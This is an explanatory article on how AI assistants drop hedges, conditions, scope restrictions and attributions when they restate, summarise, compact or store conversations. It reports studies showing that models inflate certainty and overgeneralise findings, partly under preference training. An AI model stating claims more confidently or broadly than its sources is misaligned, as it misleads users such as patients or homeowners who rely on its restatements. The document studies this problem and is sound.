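# How qualifications and conditions are lost in long conversations with AI assistants

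## What a qualification does, and what is lost without it

Conversations with AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can run to hundreds of turns, where a turn is one message from the user or one reply. In a long conversation, the assistant repeatedly has to restate things it wrote earlier, because the user asks again or wants a summary, or because the software shortens the history to make room for more. The restatement is usually shorter than the original and may leave out qualifications, which are the parts of a statement that limit it, such as "probably", "in adults over 65", "if you have no other income" or "according to the manufacturer". Without its qualifications, a sentence can still read well but claim more than the original did.

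Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether an insurance policy will pay for storm damage. At turn 3 the assistant writes, "If the damage was reported within 30 days, the policy probably covers it, for the main house only." They then discuss contractors and deductibles at length. At turn 20 the homeowner asks where things stand, and the assistant writes, "The policy covers the damage."

The second sentence uses only words from the first, so a check for invented names, numbers or dates would find none. The second sentence can still be false when the first is true, and a homeowner who relies on it can lose money.

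### Four kinds of qualification

A hedge is a word such as "probably", "may", "could" or "suggests" that lowers the certainty a statement expresses. A homeowner who reads that insurance will "probably" cover a repair might phone the insurer before signing a contractor's quote. Leaving out "probably" misleads the homeowner, who then sees no reason to call.

Linguists use the word "hedge" for two different things. One type changes the content of a sentence, as "sort of" does in "The roof is sort of damaged." The other type, such as "probably," changes only how strongly the speaker backs the sentence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the subject to George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership in a category is a matter of degree and that some hedges, those of the "sort of" type, make a category fuzzier. The philosopher Peter van Elswyk separates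 the two types in *Hedging in discourse* and gives an account of the "probably" type, the one at stake in the insurance case.

On that account, a bare statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, and a hedge overrides that default and signals something weaker. One piece of evidence is that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The policy covers the damage" but an odd reply to "The policy covers the damage, I think". Removing "probably" therefore leaves a sentence that signals knowledge, not one that is neutral about certainty. Whether a language model knows anything is disputed, but the homeowner reads the sentence by the ordinary conventions of English either way. In a companion essay, *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedges exist to alert hearers to risk, and that a hedge changes which beliefs a hearer has warrant to form.

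Hedges are harder to count than they look, for two reasons. First, they differ in strength. "Probably" implies "possibly", but not the other way round, so a rewrite that replaces "possibly" with "probably" expresses more certainty even though it still contains a hedge. Any rewrite that expresses more certainty than its source is called certainty inflation. Second, the same word can be a hedge in one exchange and not in another. If the homeowner had asked "Is it probable that the policy covers this?", then "It probably does" would answer the question without hedging.

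A scope restriction is wording that limits the cases a statement covers, such as "for the main house only" or "in this study". Dropping "for the main house only" misleads a homeowner whose detached garage lost its roof into thinking the statement covers the garage too.

A condition is the "if", "unless" or "only when" part of a claim, on which the rest of the claim depends. If an assistant says damage is covered but drops "if the damage was reported within 30 days", it misleads a homeowner who called the insurer on day 45. Instructions have conditions too. A side constraint is a user's instruction that governs how a task is done and stays in force over later turns. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" is a side constraint, and "until I confirm" is its condition.

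Attribution tells the reader who made a claim or where it came from. The turn-3 sentence has none, but suppose the assistant's only source had been an email from the homeowner's broker, and the sentence had begun "According to your broker". Without those words, the homeowner would mistake the broker's opinion for the text of the policy. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts source attribution among the markers of certainty, alongside hedges and verbs like "suggest". Van Elswyk's account explains why: "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a weaker answer than "The monstera wilted", even though it implies nothing about the speaker's own doubts. An attribution also names someone to check with, and replacing it with "reportedly" removes that name even though the claim stays weak.

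### Why the shorter sentence claims more

The two sentences can be compared by checking whether one entails the other, which means that the second must be true if the first is. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a paper on language models in legal reasoning, applies this test strictly in its annotation guidelines for contracts. "The company may disclose confidential information to affiliates" does not entail "The company may disclose confidential information", because the second sentence drops the restriction to affiliates. The guidelines label such a pair "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither guarantees the second nor rules it out.

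In the insurance example, if the storm hit the garage as well as the house, "The policy covers the damage" contradicts the turn-3 sentence, because "only" excludes the garage.

*TriQua* (2026), a paper on evaluating factual accuracy, has a similar rule for hedges and conditions. Its checking prompt instructs a model to fail any extracted claim that leaves out an "if", "unless", "might" or "could" that was in the source, because the omission turns a hypothetical statement into an absolute one.

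Dropping a condition makes a claim stronger, because the unconditional claim entails the conditional one but not the reverse. Leaving the garage aside, let A be "the homeowner reported the damage within 30 days" and C be "the policy covers the damage". In textbook logic, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so it must be true whenever C is. But "if A then C" can also be true when C is false. For example, if a hidden shape turns out to be a triangle, "if it's a square, it has four sides" is true of it, but "it has four sides" is false. At turn 20, the assistant went from "if A then C" to C, which doesn't follow.

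The step from "if A then C" to C fails on all three kinds of theory compared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), including the textbook one, which logicians call the material conditional. Someone can be confident that the policy covers damage reported in time and still doubt that it covers this damage. Even the reverse step, from C to "if A then C", is safe only for someone who is certain of C. In the entry's example, someone believes that Sue is lecturing now but rejects "if Sue had a bad accident this morning, she is lecturing now". The textbook "if" therefore differs somewhat from the everyday one, and philosophers disagree about what should replace the textbook rule.

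One of the rival theories describes the insurance case particularly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* explains that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card is a heart, the bet is off, and nobody wins or loses. At turn 3 the assistant made a bet of this kind, which is off if the report went in on day 45. At turn 20 it made an unconditional bet, which it probably loses if the report went in that late.

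People also tend to infer more from an "if" than it logically implies. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars", which most listeners take to mean that they won't be paid unless they mow. They infer this from how people talk; the sentence does not entail it. Still, a homeowner could reasonably take the turn-3 sentence as a warning about late reports, and nothing at turn 20 conveys that warning. Some "if" clauses restrict nothing. In the same paper's "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry, so a summary can omit the clause without changing any claim about the pizza. Searching for a missing "if" will therefore produce some false alarms.

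### The same loss in numbers

To judge "if A then C", suppose that A is true and ask how likely C is on that supposition. This is the Ramsey test, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the answer is a conditional probability, written P(C given A). Say that P(C given A) is 0.9. For a late report, P(C given not-A) is 0.2, since insurers sometimes let a missed deadline go. Nobody has yet asked the homeowner for the date, so P(A) is 0.5. Then

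P(C) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

which is little better than a coin flip. An assistant that repeats C with 90% confidence has taken a number that belonged to "C given A" and attached it to C. The turn-20 sentence, with no hedge at all, is further off still.

With these figures P(C) is 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A). It climbs to 0.83 when the chance of a timely report is 0.9, and it reaches 0.9 only when the timely report is certain. (Reading the turn-3 "if" as a material conditional would give yet another number, 0.95, because that conditional fails only in the 5% of cases where the homeowner reported in time and the policy still does not pay. Nobody means that by "probably" here.)

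The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general rule behind this to the logician Ernest Adams. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (one minus its probability) never exceeds the sum of the premises' improbabilities. Inferring C from "if A then C" raises the improbability from 0.1 to 0.45, so the argument, which lacks the premise A, is invalid.

### Dropped, discharged, or gone altogether

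Now suppose that at turn 9 the homeowner says they reported the damage on day 10. This discharges the 30-day condition, meaning the conversation has shown that it holds, so a restatement may leave it out. Logicians call the step from "if A then C" and A to C modus ponens. In Adams's terms, if the homeowner's word makes A 99% certain, the improbability of C is at most 0.1 + 0.01, so the assistant can put C at 89% or better. The right answer at turn 20 is "The policy probably covers the damage to the main house". Repeating the condition would be a small fault, because it would leave the homeowner wondering whether the assistant had taken the date into account.

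Meeting the condition does not remove the need for the other qualifications. A report on day 10 meets the condition, but "The policy covers the damage" still omits "probably" and "main house only".

A condition can also be partly discharged. If the homeowner writes "I think I called them in time", P(A) rises to perhaps 0.8 and P(C) to 0.76, so a careful restatement would keep the condition. If the homeowner writes "day 45", the condition has failed and the chance of coverage is 0.2. The bare sentence at turn 20 is the same in all of these cases, so someone who sees only turns 3 and 20 cannot tell whether the condition was discharged in between or dropped.

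An assistant may also leave out the whole claim. The homeowner asks for a summary and gets the contractor's quote and the deductible, with nothing about coverage. The omission creates no false belief, and the homeowner may well notice it and ask. A claim without its condition looks complete, so nothing prompts the homeowner to ask. But losing a whole side constraint, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", is as bad as losing only the "until" part, because it leaves the task with no limit.

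Some harmful omissions make a claim weaker. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for the memory systems of language models, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts". The original entails the shorter version, so a check based on entailment would pass it, even though it leaves out the severity, which might matter for a restaurant recommendation. Such a check catches claims that have become stronger than the original, but not the loss of details that someone needed.

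### Where the rewriting happens

An assistant's text is rewritten at four points: in a later turn while the whole transcript is still in view, in a summary the user asks for, when the conversation is compacted, and when information is saved to memory. Researchers have measured losses of qualifications and conditions at each point.

The first depends on the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a figure of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its current models, including the reply being written. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Earlier turns stay in the window in full until the conversation reaches the limit. Before then, a model at turn 20 still has the exact wording of turn 3 in its input, so if its reply omits the condition,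 deletion is not the cause. The model may still use that text poorly, because accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows, according to Anthropic's documentation.

When a user asks for a summary, the original is usually still in the conversation too, but the summary has to be shorter, so some words must be cut. The homeowner may also forward the summary to a spouse or a contractor who never saw turn 3.

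Compaction replaces a long conversation history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that work can continue. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, and developers can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. They can also supply their own summarization prompt, which the page recommends when the default summary drops something a later turn needs. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version that starts when the conversation passes a set number of tokens. OpenAI encrypts the result and does not intend people to read it, so a developer cannot check whether it kept the 30-day condition. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies what happens to users' side constraints at this step.

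Compaction also happens in ordinary chats, often without the user knowing. On paid Claude plans with code execution turned on, Claude automatically summarizes earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit. Anthropic keeps the full history, and Claude can still refer to it, but Claude now works mainly from the summary. A homeowner who scrolls up will still see the "if" in turn 3, but the next answer may be based on a summary that left it out.

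In a memory write, an assistant turns part of a conversation into a note stored for later sessions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves notes by topic during the chat; an older version, still used on some business plans, combines past chats into a summary that it updates every 24 hours. If the note reads "policy covers storm damage", the homeowner may see that claim months later in a new conversation that doesn't include turn 3.

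ChatGPT also revises its notes after a conversation is over. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many past chats to keep the notes current, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. The update keeps ChatGPT from suggesting restaurants in the wrong country, but it also turns a plan into a fact. The date alone doesn't confirm that the user went, and if they cancelled in June without telling ChatGPT, the new note is false.

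## Hedges when a model rewrites a passage, once and repeatedly

A model writes a memory note, a compacted history or a summary by putting a passage into new words. The simplest way to see what this does to a hedge is to give a model one sentence outside any conversation, ask for the same content in other words, and compare the two. Belem and colleagues did this with about 1,200 sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports.

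### Measuring a change in certainty

Write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Its upward part is certainty inflation, where δ is positive. Its downward part covers rewrites that are more tentative than their source. A model that scattered errors evenly in both directions would have a high total and no lean, so the two parts need separate attention.

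There is no good way to measure c. Older classifiers score each sentence alone, and their scores bunch together near the top of the scale. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore estimated δ directly, with a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output). They gave the judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was which. It picked one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

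Language models tend to favor a text because of its position, so the judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both answers picked the same text but at different strengths, the weaker answer counted. If they picked different texts, the pair counted as a tie, which happened with 7 to 18% of the science pairs, depending on the model and the task.

To check the judge, 129 people with university degrees rated pairs from a set of 240. They agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings matched the group's average opinion better than the typical participant's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The judge is therefore a fair stand-in for an average reader, and its scores are useful for comparing models and tasks. However, two readers may well disagree about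 whether a particular rewrite changed anything.

A smaller test gives some idea of how often the judge raises false alarms. On 100 pairs built to express equal certainty, an early version called 9 rewrites more certain and 4 less certain, so rates in the low teens are hard to tell from noise. Some of those calls may have been right, since people also struggled to agree about these pairs. The same version caught 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened sentences and 99 of 100 deliberately weakened ones.

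### One rewrite

The science sentences were 397 findings from SPICED, a dataset that pairs research papers with news coverage. Five models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist would. The 800 X-ray sentences came from reports at a Boston hospital, half of them selected because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased these and also put them into plain language for a patient. The share of rewrites that changed the certainty was:

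| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

When asked only to paraphrase a scientific sentence, models changed its certainty between a third and two thirds of the time. Most of these changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge marked "Clearly", the rate for news-style rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. The lower range is probably closer to the share of rewrites that would mislead a casual reader. On this stricter count, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

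Some of the changes are small but important. In one X-ray report, the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper edge of normal. The rewrite, "The heart is a normal size", lost both the hedge "appears" and the fact that the size was borderline.

On the ordinary count, most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. On science sentences, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 did each about equally often. On X-ray sentences, gpt-5.4-nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them, while Llama strengthened them only 0.6 times as often. Llama's X-ray result may be due to the judge. A classifier of the older kind rated 11.8% of Llama's X-ray paraphrases stronger than the source and 1.2% weaker, even though that kind of classifier had proved better at spotting weakened sentences than strengthened ones.

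The wording of the original sentences can't fully explain why rewrites lean toward stronger claims. A sentence that already contains "could possibly" has little room to become more tentative, so almost any change will strengthen it. Similarly, almost any change to a sentence that is already certain will weaken it, so a fair comparison looks at both groups. Among the most tentative quarter of the science sentences, every model except gpt-5.4-nano strengthened 50 to 75%. Among the most confident quarter, the models weakened 20 to 50%. For X-ray sentences, the models strengthened 25 to 30% of the most tentative quarter and, except for Llama, weakened under 16% of the most confident quarter. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite even strengthened about a fifth of the already confident science sentences, for example by changing "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

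### Larger models, less randomness, longer texts

Those five are mostly small, cheap models. Belem and colleagues tested larger ones from the same companies in spring 2026 and got mixed results on news-style rewriting. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in 69.5%, and the full gpt-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than its smaller version.

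The totals combine rewrites that strengthened claims with rewrites that weakened them. In science news, gpt-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them (31% against 15.1%). Opus 4.7 strengthened claims slightly more often than it weakened them (31.7% against 24%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so two and a half times as often. On X-ray paraphrases, all three models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Most of the results therefore fit the summary that language models inflate certainty, but the science news results for gpt-5.4, the largest GPT model, do not.

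Random word choice does not explain the distortion either. A language model normally draws each word at random from the more probable options, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. If unlucky draws caused the inflation, greedy decoding should have reduced it. Distortion rose by 9 to 20% across models, and most of the additional changes were toward stronger claims. These models seem to assign the stronger wording a higher probability.

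The evidence for whole documents is weaker. For 500 abstracts and 800 X-ray reports, the judge had to match each claim in the source to its counterpart in the rewrite before comparing the two. Depending on the model, 15 to 25% of the matched claims in abstracts changed in certainty, with 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. In the X-ray reports, only 2 to 5% of sentences changed, and for one model increases were no more common than decreases. Nobody has checked this two-step judge against human readers. Belem and colleagues tested it on 160 X-ray sentence pairs with known answers, but they used the same pairs to tune it. The figures also exclude claims that the rewrite dropped entirely.

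### Rewriting the rewrite

A long conversation may go through compaction more than once, and a user may ask for a summary of a summary. The model then writes each later version from the one before, without access to the original hedge. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and they compared every version with the original source.

In the science sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase. In the X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Softening stayed flat, below 15% for every model except Llama.

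The growth is slower than it might look. If every paraphrase independently strengthened a fifth of the sentences that had so far escaped, and none ever reverted, the share after five rounds would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The total reaches 40% instead if each of the four later rounds affects only about 7% of the remaining sentences. Presumably the first round affects the easy cases, and many of the remaining sentences are plain observations with no hedge to lose, such as "The right lung is clear".

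In one chain of rewrites, a vulnerable sentence about tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present". Each change is small enough to pass as a paraphrase. Sentences that had become stronger rarely went back, whereas sentences that had become weaker were more likely to end up stronger later.

Hedge density may explain why the two fields differ. The X-ray sources had 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words and the science sources had 1.54, so repeated paraphrasing had more hedges to change in the X-ray text. Part of that gap comes from the sampling, since half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they were uncertain. The comparison also can't separate the effect of hedge density from the effects of other differences between radiology reports and research papers.

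Longer chains suggest that the drift has a destination. In Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, models passed a text along for 50 rounds, as in the children's game. The researchers borrowed the idea of an attractor from the study of human culture: a state that texts approach from many different starting points. They fitted a line,

final value = I + s × initial value

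where a slope s near 1 means that the chain preserves differences between texts, and a slope near 0 means that it erases them. Looser instructions produced stronger attraction. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not certainty.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured certainty. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners with the same factual content but different levels of certainty, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". They sent each through 100 rounds of Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. The gap between the most and least assertive text shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60, so a text that started one point more assertive than another ended very roughly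 0.12 points more assertive.

The two most tentative texts gained 1.7 points of assertiveness on average, and the three most assertive lost 2.27. This is mostly compatible with the single rewrites' overall shift toward confidence. Belem's models also made many tentative sentences more confident and many confident ones less so, but they did the former more often. The assertive sweetener texts were also exaggerated, and a model that tones down "biological certainty" might still leave an ordinary confident sentence alone or strengthen it. Both experiments suggest that rewriting tends to make a claim with a necessary hedge more confident.

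In a separate test, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details of an invented news story about library renovations. After 100 rounds, about nine details were left, and the story had shrunk from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one round, and quotations lasted barely longer. A final request to write the story up for a human reader recovered none of the lost details.

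That half-life is less reliable than it sounds, because the story contained only two hedges, and one of them ("acknowledged concerns") is barely a hedge. The claims the researchers tracked also had a half-life of one round. The researchers report that assertions often outlived the hedges attached to them, but in some cases the whole statement must have been lost, which is less misleading than losing only the hedge.

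Attributions were also lost. A passage on data privacy set out three viewpoints with phrases such as "some observers suggest". After 100 rounds of rewriting, fewer than one of the three survived on average, and language about frameworks and principles had replaced statements of who held which view.

Readers trusted the final versions of the sweetener texts more than the originals, although the evidence about sweeteners had not changed. For the hedged text, the average rating of whether its confidence was appropriate rose from 3.72 to 4.74 out of 7 after the chain of rewrites, and credibility ratings rose as well. Each reader saw only one version, so those who read the rewritten text could not tell which hedges had been removed. But readers found the shortened library story less informative than the original, and the privacy passage less fair to the different viewpoints.

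Repeated rewriting affects facts differently. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate news articles, book summaries and film scripts out of English and back up to 100 times. The facts held up fairly well when the other language was French. In one chain through Thai, a lorry driver's fine for dropping a load of slabs gradually became a payment of $50,000 to a small car. Reducing randomness helped here. At a temperature close to zero (nearly greedy decoding), accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

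Greedy decoding had the opposite effect on certainty. The most likely reason is that the two experiments measured different failures. Wrong facts appear when random sampling picks an unlikely word, so less randomness means fewer wrong facts. But if the model's most probable wording is already too strong, removing randomness makes that wording appear more often. A developer who lowers the temperature to make summaries more accurate could therefore make them more overconfident.

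### How people retell a hedged claim

People lose hedges in conversation too, but they tend to do so by leaving out the hedged detail altogether. In a 2010 conference abstract available from the Society for Text and Discourse (2022), Kris Liu and Jean Fox Tree examined spontaneous stories and two retellings of each. When a storyteller hedged a quantity, both the storyteller and the listener were less likely to mention that quantity later. The word "like", as in "like twenty people", had no such effect.

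In their later paper, *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012), listeners who retold a story to someone else again tended to leave out the hedged details. But when they answered questions on their own, they remembered hedged details better than details marked with "like". They had evidently stored the hedged information but judged it too uncertain to repeat.

Suppose a contractor tells a homeowner that the roof will cost "maybe nine thousand". A homeowner who behaves like Liu and Fox Tree's listeners might tell a spouse that the contractor came by but leave out the figure. The models in Belem's experiments would more likely drop the "maybe" and report a cost of nine thousand. Leaving out the figure loses information but creates no false belief. The comparison is loose because the listeners were free to drop things, whereas a model told to paraphrase one sentence can hardly leave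 out its only claim. *Retelling Is Not the Same as Recalling*, a review of research on memory, makes the related point that what people include depends on their goals and their audience.

There are also good reasons for a hedge to disappear. *Collaboration Under Uncertainty in Unscripted Conversations* reports experiments in which one person described abstract shapes to another, with phrases like "looks kinda like an eagle". Speakers hedged more on the first mention than on later ones. The hedge prompted the listener to offer their own description, and once the two had agreed on "the eagle", the hedge was presumably no longer needed, much like a condition that has been met. A test that counts every lost hedge as an error would wrongly penalize this, although the single-sentence experiments involve no such exchange.

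Professional writing is closer to what the models do. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Their replication study has the same title as the original, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, and summarizes its findings. A third or more of the releases gave stronger advice, made stronger causal claims or drew bolder conclusions about humans than the paper did. News stories tended to repeat the exaggeration, but exaggerated releases were no more likely to attract coverage.

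A follow-up study, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, suggests that most of this exaggeration is unintentional and comes from trying to be clear, accessible and striking in a few words. It also reports that causal overstatement in press releases declined after the original research drew attention to it.

*It happened to a friend of a friend*, a study of rumors, simulates how long a source label lasts as a rumor passes from person to person. If each person hears the rumor from only one other person, the label at best keeps its initial share of the population. If each person hears it from three people, the label can last much longer, because one of the three is likely to have kept it. The model chains above were all of the first kind, with each rewrite based on a single text. An assistant working from a summary of a summary also has only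 one source, unless it can still see turn 3 and check against it.

### Why the models do it

There is little evidence that models strengthen claims they "believe" and soften those they doubt. Belem and colleagues asked the models for their own position on each science claim and compared it with the change in the claim's certainty. The correlation was close to zero, at about −0.1. The X-ray results also count against the idea, because most models inflated those sentences despite having no basis for an opinion about fluid around a stranger's lungs.

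General scientific claims resemble text in the models' training data, so a model might also replace their wording with familiar, more confident phrasing. That would fit the lower rates for X-ray sentences, which describe one patient. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured how familiar each sentence was.

Shortening is part of the cause, since hedges take up words and shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate claims. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models had still strengthened 45 to 55% of the news-style sentences. Those models replaced weak words with strong ones, such as writing "Researchers have discovered" where the paper had "provide evidence".

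That phrase is a cliché of science journalism, and imitation of genre probably explains much of the gap between news style and plain paraphrase, which was 27 points for Claude Haiku and 15 for Gemini Flash-Lite. Radiologists, by contrast, have established conventions for grading uncertainty, which a model may have learned along with the vocabulary. Genre can't explain all of the inflation, though, because the models also inflated certainty when they weren't asked for journalism. The same judge found changed certainty in only 23.9% of the human-written news versions of these findings, against 44 to 75% for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and more context, but the models appear to exaggerate the style they are imitating.

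The remaining possible cause is preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If people prefer decisive answers, the model learns to be decisive. The main evidence comes from Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues' *Relying on the unreliable* (2024), which compared models before and after such training. According to Belem and colleagues' summary of that work, models favored emphatic wording only after preference training, and both the human raters and the reward models (programs trained to predict the raters' choices) penalized expressions of uncertainty. However, Zhou's models were answering questions, and a model that states its own answers too firmly will not necessarily strengthen someone else's sentences when it rewrites them.

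In the 2026 results, Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains of rewrites ended in moderate confidence, and gpt-5.4 mostly softened the science news it rewrote. If training simply rewarded decisiveness, the chains should have ended in bold assertion. The reader ratings suggest a way to reconcile these results with Zhou's findings. Readers thought the confidence of the final text was more appropriate than that of either the hedged original or the most assertive original (4.41 to 3.65 for the latter comparison). Raters with that preference would teach a model to sound moderately sure of everything, so it would strengthen hedged claims and tone down boasts. The ratings are only suggestive, because a hundred rewrites had also polished the prose in other ways.

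Training of this general kind can move the endpoint of a chain. Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, shifted the attractors for the properties they measured. Giving the same sentences to one model before and after its preference training could settle whether that training also moves the endpoint for certainty. Belem and colleagues used only models already trained to follow instructions, so their data can't show which habits the models learned from ordinary text and which ones raters rewarded.

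## Scope restrictions in summaries

A model's summary can be as tentative as the original, or more so, and still claim too much. One medical abstract compared aspirin with enoxaparin, another drug that prevents blood clots. Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, more of those on aspirin had a clot with symptoms within 90 days. Meta's Llama 3.3 summarized the result as "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations.

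The summary adds a hedge, "suggests", to the quoted finding. But it omits the restriction to osteoarthritis and the 90-day limit, so the claim now also covers people who had a hip replaced after a fracture, and clots that form months later. The summary might well score as more cautious than its source on a test that compares only certainty, like the one Belem and colleagues used.

Scope and certainty are different, but a broader claim is harder to be sure of. Suppose a result has a 90% chance of holding for patients like those in the trial and, if it does, a 60% chance of holding for everyone else too. The broad claim then has a 54% chance of being true (0.9 × 0.6). A summary that drops the restriction to those patients but keeps the word "probably" therefore overstates the evidence.

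The enoxaparin summary comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and counted how many made broader claims than their sources.

### What the study compared

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts by working backward from December 2023, taking 25 from each of eight journals. Four of the journals were medical (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*). The other four, including *Nature* and *Science*, were ones the researchers call multidisciplinary. These abstracts were the source for 4,300 of the summaries. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles, each of which also had a short summary by a human expert in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

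There were three prompts. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, wording that had improved accuracy in an earlier study. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

Two coders marked each text as "generalized" if any of its statements of results took one of three forms, and otherwise as "restricted".

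One way a summary can lose scope restrictions is by using a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a limiting word or figure such as "some", "most" or "75%". One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

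A summary can also remove a scope restriction by putting a past result in the present tense. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in its summary that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change of tense turns a result about the people in one trial into a general claim about coffee.

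In the last form, the summary turns a finding's implications into a recommendation. One abstract ended with the statement that its findings "have immediate implications for government communicators". In its summary, Claude 2 wrote that government communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

### How often summaries were broader

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of those abstracts contained one. A dash means the study reports no result for that prompt.

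| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study's headline rates subtract the 20 abstracts that were already generalized, and run from 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They also subtract the abstracts that a model narrowed. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed 3, for a net 45. The highest possible score is therefore 80, and with the accuracy prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts it could have.

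The headline rates apply only to medicine. Of the other 100 abstracts, 88 already contained a generalized conclusion. The study reports summary results for these abstracts only for the four older models. With the simple prompt, between 83 and 91 of each model's summaries contained a generalized conclusion, which is almost no net change. Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of abstracts (20 and 88). The study could therefore detect broadening mainly in abstracts from journals with that preference.

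Some of the published comparisons sound larger than they are because they are odds ratios. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Peters and Chin-Yee reported that the odds of generalizing were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3's summaries as for the abstracts. The share that generalized was 20% for the abstracts and 89% for the summaries written with the simple prompt, which is about four and a half times as high.

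### Asking for accuracy, and turning down randomness

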